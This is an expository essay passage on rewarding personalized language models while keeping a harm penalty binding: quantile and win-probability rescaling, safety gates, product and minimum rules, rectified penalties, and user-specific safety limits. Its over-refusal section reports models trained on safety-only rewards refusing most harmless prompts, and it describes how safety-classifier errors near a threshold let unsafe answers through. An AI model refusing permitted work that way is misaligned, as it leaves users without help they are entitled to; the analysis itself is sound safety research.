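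The protection weakens if the designer updates the reference between rounds of training. Matrenok and colleagues suggest doing this because quantiles become less informative once the model has improved far beyond the starting model. But each round can then make a user's favourite response up to ten times as likely as it was before that round. Without a penalty, the harmful response in the example would reach about 1% after one round, 9.5% after two and 61% after three. With a penalty above 1, it would become less likely in every round.

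With that penalty added, QRPO's simple formula for $Z$ no longer applies, because $q-\lambda c$ isn't uniformly distributed. The designer could train on pairs or estimate the new $Z$, which is much easier than with raw rewards because $q-\lambda c$ can't exceed 1. Ranking responses by their raw totals would restore the formula, but it would also let strong preferences override the penalty again. In the first example, the harmful response has the highest raw total, 35, so its quantile would again be 1.

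Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, and REBEL trains on the size of the reward difference between two responses. The table gives the best models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and training data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
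| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

On LeetCode programming problems, solutions passed an average of 32.7% of tests after QRPO and 26.1% after REBEL, up from 20.9% before training. REBEL is the most relevant comparison because both methods used the same reward model, but only REBEL kept the size of the reward differences. Discarding size evidently didn't prevent good results, although the methods also differ in other ways.

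The ranks in the chat experiments were also very coarse, because QRPO used only one reference per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, the quantile only shows whether a response scores at least as high as that reference. This was enough to improve a model for users in general, but it would help little with personalization. A blunt diet plan and a blunt plan with the user's favourite recipes would both score 1 if both beat the reference. None of the experiments included personal rewards or a harm penalty.

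### Win probabilities

Quantiles give a tiny preference the same weight as a large one. If the five raw rewards were 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the quantiles would still be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At $\lambda=0.2$, the harmful response would win even though the user would pick it over the next-best response only 50.2% of the time. Ranking the nearly constant scores that Zhang and He observed would turn noise into a full ordering.

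Poddar and colleagues replace unequally scaled rewards with the average probability that the user would prefer a response to the others in a comparison set. This is the same formula as Fu and colleagues' Preference As Reward, with the comparison set as the references. It changes less abruptly than a quantile, which counts each comparison as a win or a loss, because a win probability counts a near-tie as about half a win. The two methods give the following scores for the two sets of rewards when each response is compared with the other four.

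| Place in the ranking | Quantile, either set | Win probability, rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 | Win probability, rewards 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0.11 | 0.494 |
| Second lowest | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.497 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.500 |
| Second highest | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.503 |
| Highest (harmful) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.506 |

With win probabilities, a penalty of 0.2 easily outweighs the nearly indifferent user's preference but not the stronger one, where the harmful response still leads by 0.80 to 0.64. To outweigh the stronger preference, the designer needs a weight above 0.36, compared with 0.25 for quantiles. A weight of 1 is enough for every user with either method.

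Win probabilities still depend on the scale of the raw rewards. Multiplying the tiny rewards by 1,000 gives 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the win probabilities then almost match the quantiles. A reward model that learns a huge reward gap from a trivial but consistent preference will therefore produce a nearly strict ranking. The method limits how much harm that error can outweigh but doesn't correct it.

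In Poddar and colleagues' maze task, agents reached the user's goal more often when trained on win probabilities, calculated against 1,000 states drawn from the recorded data, than when trained on raw rewards or two other rescaled versions. Dividing the rewards by their average worked very badly, probably because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero and their average can be close to zero or negative. Dividing by the largest reward worked better, and it did about as well as win probabilities in a task where a robot arm moved a box.

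Poddar and colleagues didn't rescale the rewards in two household-robot tasks. The robot only had to choose the best option in a single step, so the order of the scores was enough, as in best-of-N without a harm penalty.

### Dependence on the comparison set

A response's quantile depends on the reference responses it is compared with. The quantile gap between a harmful response and a safe one equals the share of reference responses that the user likes at least as much as the safe response but less than the harmful one. A designer can therefore change the gap by choosing different reference responses, even if the user and the two responses stay the same.

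The user who almost always picks the near-starvation diet has raw rewards of 0.5 for the moderate plan and 5.5 for the diet. If the comparison set consists of ten refusals, both responses beat all of them and score 1, so any penalty on the diet makes the plan win. If the set instead has two refusals and eight crash diets that the user likes more than the plan but less than the near-starvation diet, the plan scores 0.2 and the near-starvation diet still scores 1. A penalty of 0.5 then leaves the near-starvation diet ahead, by 0.5 to 0.2.

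In social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences into decisions, this is a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The choice between two options changes because of other options that are not chosen. Win probabilities have the same weakness because they also average over a comparison set.

The gap is small when the starting model rarely writes harmful responses but can write the safe response that the user likes best, because only harmful references can rank between that response and a harmful one. If 1 in 1,000 of the model's responses is harmful, the gap is at most 0.001, and a small penalty is enough. If an unusual prompt makes half its responses harmful, the gap can reach 0.5. A small $\lambda$ that works on ordinary prompts may therefore fail where the starting model is already unsafe, but a weight above $1/\delta$ is enough in both cases.

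Comparing responses across prompts would make matters worse. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) points out that a reward of 5 could be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. When prompts differ, its method therefore ranks responses only within a batch of 25 to the same prompt. With ranks numbered from 0 to 24, the quantile of a response is

$$\frac{\text{rank}+1}{26}$$

The best response gets 25/26 and the worst gets 1/26, however good or bad the batch is. If a designer drew new batches from the model as it learned, a response of the same quality would also rank lower as the others improved.

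As with the sigmoid, a designer could use every user's reward model to score the same set of reference answers for each prompt. Every user's quantiles would then be relative to the same answers. The set would still need to cover the range of answers users might want.

The alternative is a scale with fixed labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates the probability that a response deserves each rating in a fixed set. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie parts of the scale to absolute quality, so a response's score doesn't depend on the responses it is compared with. The scale is bounded, but users may apply the labels differently, so a personal version would need labels from each user in addition to their choices.

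### The case for measuring intensity

Ranks don't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Suppose someone with diabetes plans to fast for Ramadan and asks how to do it as safely as possible. The most useful answer has a harm score of 0.3 because it discusses insulin doses. Another user asks for a joke about their boss and faintly prefers a version with a mild insult, which also scores 0.3. If each of these answers ranks just above the best harmless one in a group of five, the quantile gap is 0.25 in both cases. At $\lambda=1$, the penalty rules out both answers. A good measure of intensity could allow the first and still reject the second.

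In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a general argument for collecting such a measure. They prove that an algorithm that sees only which response people prefer cannot always select the model they like best. For example, one model might be better at answering a medical question and another at writing a poem. Two developers agree on which medical answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their recorded choices are identical, so any such algorithm must pick the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

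Such trade-offs occur in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the overall loss fell. Training had made some answers worse while improving others, without any data on which improvements mattered more.

To measure the strength of preferences, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's answers by that person's standard deviation, so the values aren't in dollars. For example, replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures had a high value of 6.34, while getting a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" had a low value of 0.13.

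In the most direct test, annotators gave their overall preference between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on stated payments favoured the model the annotators preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases, and training on payments matched their preference in 92% of those.

In a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on payments made little difference to how often the model favoured the preferred response (51.6%, compared with 51.1% for DPO). When the researchers weighted each case by the stated payment, the gap grew to 3.9 percentage points (56.7%, compared with 52.8%). On style, DPO did better (66.7%, compared with 55.6%). The payments seem to have shifted training towards the cases people considered important.

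This is good evidence that intensity contains useful information, but these payments differ from a personal reward. Nobody had to pay them, and Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preferences as those of a single model developer, so the person stating the payment has no reason to resist a harm penalty. Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation also removes most of the information about whether one person cares more than another, and mainly preserves which of a person's own preferences are stronger.

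*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals of intensity that are easier to collect, such as how quickly people choose, on the theory that quick choices reflect strong preferences. People differ in speed, so the method compares signals only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to produce larger reward gaps for those nearer the top. If each group contains only one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss.

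The results depend heavily on the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset in which four crowdworkers from a pool of 227 judged each pair. Using agreement among the four as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Response time performed poorly, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that other questions in the survey distorted the timings.

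A personal reward comes from one user, so there is no agreement between annotators to measure. That leaves only what the user says and how the user behaves, and those signals helped little or not at all here. The method also doesn't fix the overall scale. If a reward model puts every comparison in the right order, multiplying all its gaps by ten improves the fit further, as it does with Bradley–Terry. The method can learn that one preference is stronger than another, but a designer still couldn't compare either with a fixed harm penalty.

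Graded questions also help a designer learn about a whole population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each person and each response as a vector, and takes the person's utility from a response to be the product of the two. If each person answers one ordinary comparison, the designer can find the response with the highest average utility, but can't tell how unequal the utilities are. For example, if half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever they disagree about.

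Asking each person one graded question, whether they prefer one response to another by more than some threshold, is enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes for almost any threshold. Two ordinary comparisons per person are also enough. These results assume a very large population and a rich enough choice of questions. They also assume that every person's vector has the same length, so nobody cares more about everything than anyone else. Graded answers can therefore reveal what people disagree about, but this theorem doesn't show that they can put different users' rewards on a common scale.

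### Keeping intensity away from the penalty

A defender of ranks can accept that the intensity of a preference matters and still deny that it should justify harm. Among equally safe responses to one prompt, replacing raw scores with ranks doesn't change the favourite, provided there are no ties. Intensity matters when training has to improve some answers at the expense of others. Kaufmann and colleagues add that it matters when outcomes are uncertain, for example in choosing between an action that usually goes well but sometimes ends in catastrophe and one that is always mediocre.

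A designer can use intensity for the first purpose without weakening the penalty. Let $m$ be a measure of how much the user cares about a prompt, and train on

$$m\,\big(q_u(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)\big)$$

The factor $m$ multiplies the preference and the penalty equally, so it can't change which response scores highest. It only makes the model move further from its starting behaviour on prompts that matter more, as a smaller $\beta$ would. If $\lambda$ is large enough to rank the safe response first, a stronger preference pushes the model harder towards that response. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with a harm penalty.

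Better data on preference intensity can also improve how responses are ranked. Kaufmann and colleagues' best intensity signal made the reward model rank responses more accurately. A designer could learn the reward from such a signal, then convert the reward to quantiles for the combined score.

This reply works less well for slight harms. The person with diabetes would still lose the useful answer, because $m$ multiplies both sides. If the harm is small and falls mainly on the user, a designer might want a strong preference to outweigh it. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 would allow the useful answer, but it would also allow the insulting joke. Only a measure of intensity inside the trade-off can separate the two, and the designer must then decide how much harm a strong preference can outweigh.

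Bradley–Terry scores are a poor choice for that measure because they reflect how consistently someone chooses, not how much the choice matters. The stated payments also had more values near the centre and fewer extremes than the distribution Whitfill and Slocum derive from the Bradley–Terry model. On held-out pairs, the rewards implied by DPO predicted what people said they would pay with more than twice the squared error of rewards trained on payments. Part of that gap is expected, since only the second model had trained on payments.

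Replacing Bradley–Terry scores with ranks therefore loses less information about the intensity of preferences than the size of the scores suggests. It would lose more if the designer had a reliable measure of intensity, but stated payments may not stay reliable once they affect the harm penalty. A user who wants the near-starvation diet could name an enormous price without having to pay it. Charging the price would discourage exaggeration, but it would also let people buy harmful answers. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying payments from a fixed budget, so users would have to give up influence over some answers to gain it over others. Someone who cares mostly about the diet could still spend the whole budget on it.

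## Rules that put safety first whatever the reward

Bounds and ranks limit how much a preference can count, but the designer must still choose a $\lambda$ large enough to outweigh that limit. Other rules combine the two scores without subtraction. Some provide safety priority, meaning that no amount of personal reward makes an unsafe response score above an acceptable safe one. A strong preference can still override the others, although they appear to provide the same protection.

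Most of these rules use a helpfulness score $h$ and replace the harm cost with a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is completely safe. In existing systems $h$ is the same for everyone, but a bounded personal reward could replace it. Suppose a user asks for a crash diet. Response A gives a near-starvation plan with a few warnings ($s = 0.3$, $h = 1$). Response B recommends a dietitian and says little else ($s = 1$, $h = 0.2$).

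| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ if it is below 0.5, otherwise $h$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| −10 if $s$ is below 0.5, otherwise $h$ | −10 | 0.2 | B |
| $h \times s$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| The lower of $h$ and $s$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| $s$ alone | 0.3 | 1 | B |

### Gates

A gate scores a response differently depending on whether it passes a safety threshold. Meta used one to train the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its researchers tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, and the reward was

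$$R=\begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt has a tag or } s<0.15\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On an untagged prompt, response A passes this gate and wins on helpfulness. Raising the threshold to 0.5 stops A from passing, but A still wins because its safety score of 0.3 is then compared with B's helpfulness score of 0.2. B wins only if the prompt is tagged, by 1 to 0.3. Without a tag, an unsafe response can score up to the threshold, so it can beat any safe response whose helpfulness score is below the threshold. This would often happen with a user who strongly dislikes refusals.

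To put safety first, the gate has to place every unsafe response below every safe one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes safety classifiers for Alibaba's Qwen models, comes close to this. Here $h$ is the raw score of a separate helpfulness model:

$$R=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

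Response B now wins, even if the classifier counts it as a refusal. But the rule only limits how high an unsafe response can score and sets no minimum for a safe one. If a personal reward replaced $h$ and were −12 for a refusal, the refusal would lose to a harmful answer the user loved, which would score −10.

Setting a minimum for the personal reward closes this gap. *AlphaAlign* (2025) normalizes helpfulness so that safe but weaker answers don't receive negative rewards, because those could interfere with the safety signal. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains agents that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative score and scores safe ones by their helpfulness. Every safe answer therefore scores higher than any unsafe one, as long as helpfulness can't be negative.

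If the personal reward lies between 0 and 1 and unsafe responses score −10, safe responses score at least 10 points higher than unsafe ones for every user. In KL-regularized training at $\beta=1$, this lowers the odds of an unsafe response relative to a safe one by a factor of at least 22,000. The designer still has to choose the threshold, but only once, because all users share the safety score.

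### Products

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. One reward model scores how well a response complies with the content policy ($s$), another scores how helpful it is ($h$), and the reward is $h\cdot s$. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the response is, while a borderline violation gets partial credit.

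The product chooses response A, by 0.3 to 0.2. Taking the logarithm shows why:

$$\log(h\cdot s)=\log h+\log s$$

Logarithms preserve order, so multiplying the scores ranks responses the same way as adding their logarithms with equal weights. Response A loses 1.2 points for being less than completely safe, and response B loses 1.6 for being unhelpful. The safety term overrides any difference in helpfulness only when $s$ is 0, because its logarithm is then minus infinity. At a safety score of 0.01, a dangerous response still ranks above a completely safe one if it is more than 100 times as helpful.

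Personal rewards can produce such ratios. In an earlier example, a user preferred a refusal to the reference answer with probability 0.001 and harmful instructions to the reference answer with probability 0.99, so the instructions would score 990 times as high on helpfulness. Even a safety score of 0 doesn't always make a harmful response lose, because a safe answer that the user finds worthless also gets a combined score of 0 and the two tie. A floor on personal scores helps here too. If the floor is 0.2, a completely safe response beats any response with a safety score under 0.2.

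Because OpenAI's helpfulness score also counts indirect help, B would win if it included enough useful advice to raise its helpfulness above 0.3.

The results without personal rewards are good. OpenAI's researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training, which taught one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion model was safer when a request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe otherwise. When the request was malicious, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the refusal model's.

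Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of what was safe. They rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, against 87% of the first's. They found the second model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than those of its predecessor o3, which had been trained to refuse. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in many ways besides this training.

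In the controlled experiment, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe on malicious requests than the model trained to refuse, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor. This pattern would be expected from a reward that multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small loss of safety.

### Minimums and safety-only rewards

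Judging each response by the lower of its helpfulness and safety scores prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other. This rule still chooses A over B, because B's low helpfulness counts against it as much as low safety would. A harmful response beats a completely safe one whenever both of its scores are higher than the safe one's helpfulness score.

Beacon, the method in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, uses the minimum more carefully. With an honesty score $o$, its reward for a correctly formatted response is

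$$R=\begin{cases} s & \text{on harmful prompts}\\ \min\!\left(s,\;\dfrac{s+h+o}{3}\right) & \text{on harmless prompts}\end{cases}$$

B wins in both cases. On a harmful prompt, it scores 1 and A scores 0.3. On a harmless one, A scores at most 0.3 and B at least 0.4, whatever their honesty scores. More generally, if all the scores lie between 0 and 1, a completely safe response scores at least a third even if the user hates it, and no response with a safety score below a third can beat it. The rule therefore ranks a completely safe response above clearly dangerous ones without a penalty weight, although a response with a safety score of 0.5 can still win.

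Using only the safety score on harmful prompts is stricter, but it removes personalization for those prompts. The user who loves blunt orders would be no more likely to get a blunt version of the moderate diet plan than a gentle one. A gate with a floor avoids this, because the personal reward still ranks the responses that pass.

### The rectified penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps a fixed penalty weight but applies the penalty only when the average harm cost exceeds a limit $d$:

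$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)$$

Its Theorem 4.1 compares the solution with the best policy that respects the limit exactly. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the solution earns at least as much reward as that policy. If, in addition,

$$\lambda\ge\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

then its average harm cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

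Suppose the solution exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Its penalty would then be more than $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at least $R_{\max}$, so its total would be below 0. The policy that stays within the limit has no penalty, so its total is just its reward. If that reward is at least 0, this policy has a higher total than the solution, which contradicts the solution being optimal.

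The proof therefore assumes that the safe policy's average reward isn't negative, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. If the average can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the weight has to be twice as large. This matters for personal rewards because a user may strongly dislike every safe answer.

The rule also requires personal rewards to be bounded, since no weight is large enough if they aren't. To keep the excess within 0.05, a designer needs a $\lambda$ of 100 if $R_{\max}$ is 5, and 1,000 if it is 50. The researchers recommend a moderate $\lambda$ rather than calculating it from $R_{\max}$. When they set it to 30, all responses in one test fell within the safe range, but many became much less helpful. At that weight, an $R_{\max}$ of 50 would allow an excess ($\varepsilon$) of up to 1.67, so the theorem would guarantee nothing, because their harm costs only run from 0 to 1.

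As with Safe RLHF, a limit on average harm can hide severe harm to a few people. If harmful answers score 1 for harm and safe ones score 0, a limit of 0.05 allows 5% of answers to be harmful. Because harm below the limit isn't penalized, a model that maximizes total reward would give as many harmful answers as the limit allows. It would give them to the users with the largest reward gaps, whose preferences a safety rule most needs to restrain.

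The same paper has a version for best-of-N that avoids this by applying the limit to each response:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;c(x,y)-d\big)$$

If at least one candidate is within the limit and has a nonnegative reward, the selected response exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ under the same condition on $\lambda$. In the test case, with harm measured as $1-s$ and a limit of 0.5, A exceeds the limit by 0.2 and B is selected once $\lambda$ is above 4. When the researchers selected from ten responses to each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe and 73 both safe and helpful. When they selected from the responses of a model trained with Safe RLHF, the counts were 49 and 44.

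### Errors near the threshold

With a gate, a tiny change in the safety score can decide whether a response is allowed. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below Llama 2's threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, those responses would be scored on helpfulness alone.

Selecting among several responses makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a response deserves a safety score of 0.45, and the safety model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The response passes 31% of the time. If the language model writes ten such responses and the safety model's errors on them are independent, at least one passes 97.5% of the time, and a user who prefers it to the safe alternatives will get it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the chance that at least one passes to 6%, but an acceptable response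 that deserves 0.65 would then fail 69% of the time.

The quality of the safety model can matter more than the rule. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the original Safe RLHF harm model caught all 534 unsafe responses in a test but also marked 422 of 466 safe ones as unsafe. A gate based on this model would block nearly everything. One of the misjudged responses told a novelist that picking a lock without tools isn't realistic and suggested calling a locksmith. The paper's own harm model, trained on the same data with simple safe and unsafe labels, misjudged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues had reported that the original model classified 95.6% of responses correctly, so the comparison may depend on the data or the exact model tested.

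Another experiment in the paper varied the harm model and the training rule separately. With the Safe RLHF harm model, the rectified penalty raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 70.3%. With the new harm model, the penalty raised it from 75.3% to 93.6%.

### No signal when every response fails

A strict rule can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same low score, every advantage is zero. When a model gives a safe response with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

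$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If each response has a probability $p=0.01$ of being safe, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one safe response. Training therefore has the fewest safe responses to learn from on the prompts where the model is most dangerous. In the Beacon experiments, about half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe during training with ordinary GRPO. The Qwen team dropped prompts whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe, which saves computation but also leaves out the hardest cases.

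A gate can keep some signal by ranking unsafe responses by how unsafe they are. For a personal reward $\tilde r_u$ between 0 and 1 and a threshold $\tau$, one possible rule is

$$R=\begin{cases}\tilde r_u & \text{if } s\ge\tau\\ s-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, A scores −0.7 and B scores 0.2. The rule combines the strict order of the Qwen gate with Llama 2's use of the safety score below the threshold. Multiplying the lower branch by 10 would widen the gap enough for training with a larger $\beta$.

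This rule only compares the responses the model writes, so if all eight are unsafe, GRPO will reinforce the least unsafe ones. Beacon therefore also trains the model on a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. In an ablation on an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. But it also raised wrongful refusals on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 10.2% to 14.4%.

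### Over-refusal

A model rewarded only for safety can score well by refusing everything. The Qwen team trained a small model on a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for all others. As measured by one safety classifier, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. About nine in ten test prompts were harmful, so many of the refusals were appropriate. But if the 96.6% figure covers the whole test set, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.

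The gate with separate limits for unsafe answers and refusals did much better. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and the same classifier judged 98.1% of responses safe. A stricter judge rated 86.5% safe, compared with 99.7% for the safety-only reward, so some of the additional answers were probably unsafe. The gate also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 55.9% to 51.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

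Beacon limits over-refusal by using separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and a KL term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless ones. On the eight-billion-parameter model, the complete method wrongly refused 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. The rate was 7.8% without the separate rewards, 6.6% without the KL term, and 14.4% without either.

Over-refusal would affect some users of a personalized system more than others. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a crime novelist who asks about poisons will have far more requests near the threshold than someone who asks for recipes. A strict rule may therefore serve the nurse and the novelist worse, even though it treats all users' preferences equally.

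### Users who want more caution

Some of the strongest personal preferences are for less risk. A parent may want no violence in anything shown to a young child, and someone with a peanut allergy needs every recipe to be free of peanuts. These preferences usually don't conflict with the shared harm penalty, but remedies for extreme rewards can weaken their effect. If the personal reward lies between −1 and 1, KL-regularized training at $\beta=1$ can lower the odds of a recipe with peanuts, relative to one without, by at most a factor of 7.4. That reduction is far too small for an allergy, though it would be ample for an ingredient someone merely dislikes, such as coriander.

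A designer can treat a user's safety needs as limits rather than preferences. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for film and game recommendations. In one example, a user with a severe phobia of firearms asks for a film about a woman who fights monsters, to show to an eight-year-old girl. *Resident Evil* fits that description but is plainly unsuitable.

For films, they defined 20 kinds of sensitivity and calculated a risk score between 0 and 1 for each film and sensitivity. The score is normally a weighted average of ratings for categories such as violence and frightening scenes. An average can miss a specific trigger, such as the death of an animal in an otherwise gentle film. The final risk is therefore the larger of the average and a second score, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, so a single trigger is enough to rule a film out.

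By this measure, 35% of GPT-5.2's top five film recommendations violated the user's limits, compared with 1.2% for a model that Hao and colleagues trained. Their model found 11.1% of the films that people had recommended in the original conversations, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. Part of the safety gain is expected, because only their model was trained on these risk scores. But human raters found violations in fewer than 0.5% of recommendations from two of their other models.

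The risk scores aren't perfect, however. In a check of 50 conversations, the films that remained after filtering respected the user's limit only 74% of the time. The training is also less strict than the definition of risk, because it adds a normalized penalty for violations to the other rewards, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

What is safe can also depend on a user's health. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *PSG-Agent* that an ordinary painkiller may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone who takes anticoagulants. Their system builds a profile from the user's past conversations and uses it to set risk thresholds for that user. It then checks an agent's plans, tool use and answers against those thresholds, which become stricter after recent violations.

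Choices alone may not reveal whether a preference is about safety. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, asked users to compare clips of simulated car racing and say whether safety was the reason for their choice. In one suggested setting, a choice made for safety gets a training label of 1 and any other choice gets 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 leads to a reward gap of 1.1 between the clips, however often the user repeats the choice, while a label of 1 sets no upper limit on the gap. The lack of a limit is dangerous when an extreme preference competes with a harmlessness penalty, but here it makes requests for caution stronger than ordinary tastes. In tests with real users, training on the stated reasons could make driving significantly safer, though it sometimes reduced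 performance.

### Tightening without loosening

These ideas suggest a design in which personal signals can tighten the shared limit but never loosen it. Let $p_u(x,y)$ be a personal safety score, equal to 1 when the user has no special need. The system combines it with the shared score as

$$s_u(x,y)=\min\big(s(x,y),\;p_u(x,y)\big)$$

and applies a gate with a floor to the result. The minimum works well here because both scores measure safety, so there is no unhelpfulness for it to punish. For someone with a peanut allergy, a satay recipe might have a shared score of 1 and a personal score of 0, and it fails. For the user who always picks the near-starvation diet, the shared score of 0.3 stays in place whatever their choices suggest.

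Users gain little by exaggerating under this design. A user could falsely report that moderate diets are unsafe for them, but this would only block the moderate plan, not unblock the blocked diet. The user's tastes still determine which permitted response they get. The main risk is that a mistaken profile could take away useful answers from someone who never asked for protection. Letting users see and remove their own restrictions would help, since removing them can only return a user to the limit shared by all users.

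The design is too strict for people with a legitimate reason to go beyond that limit. *Palette* (2026) takes the opposite approach for authorized users. It defines one set of requests that the general rules permit and another that is legitimate for a particular user, and aims to allow everything in the user's set. A hospital toxicologist, for example, could get information that the general rules withhold. A system that can only tighten the general rules would allow only the requests in both sets.

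Permission to go further requires evidence other than the user's choices, such as a verified professional role. The toxicologist and someone planning a poisoning might pick the same detailed answers equally consistently, so a reward learned from those choices can't be used to tell them apart.
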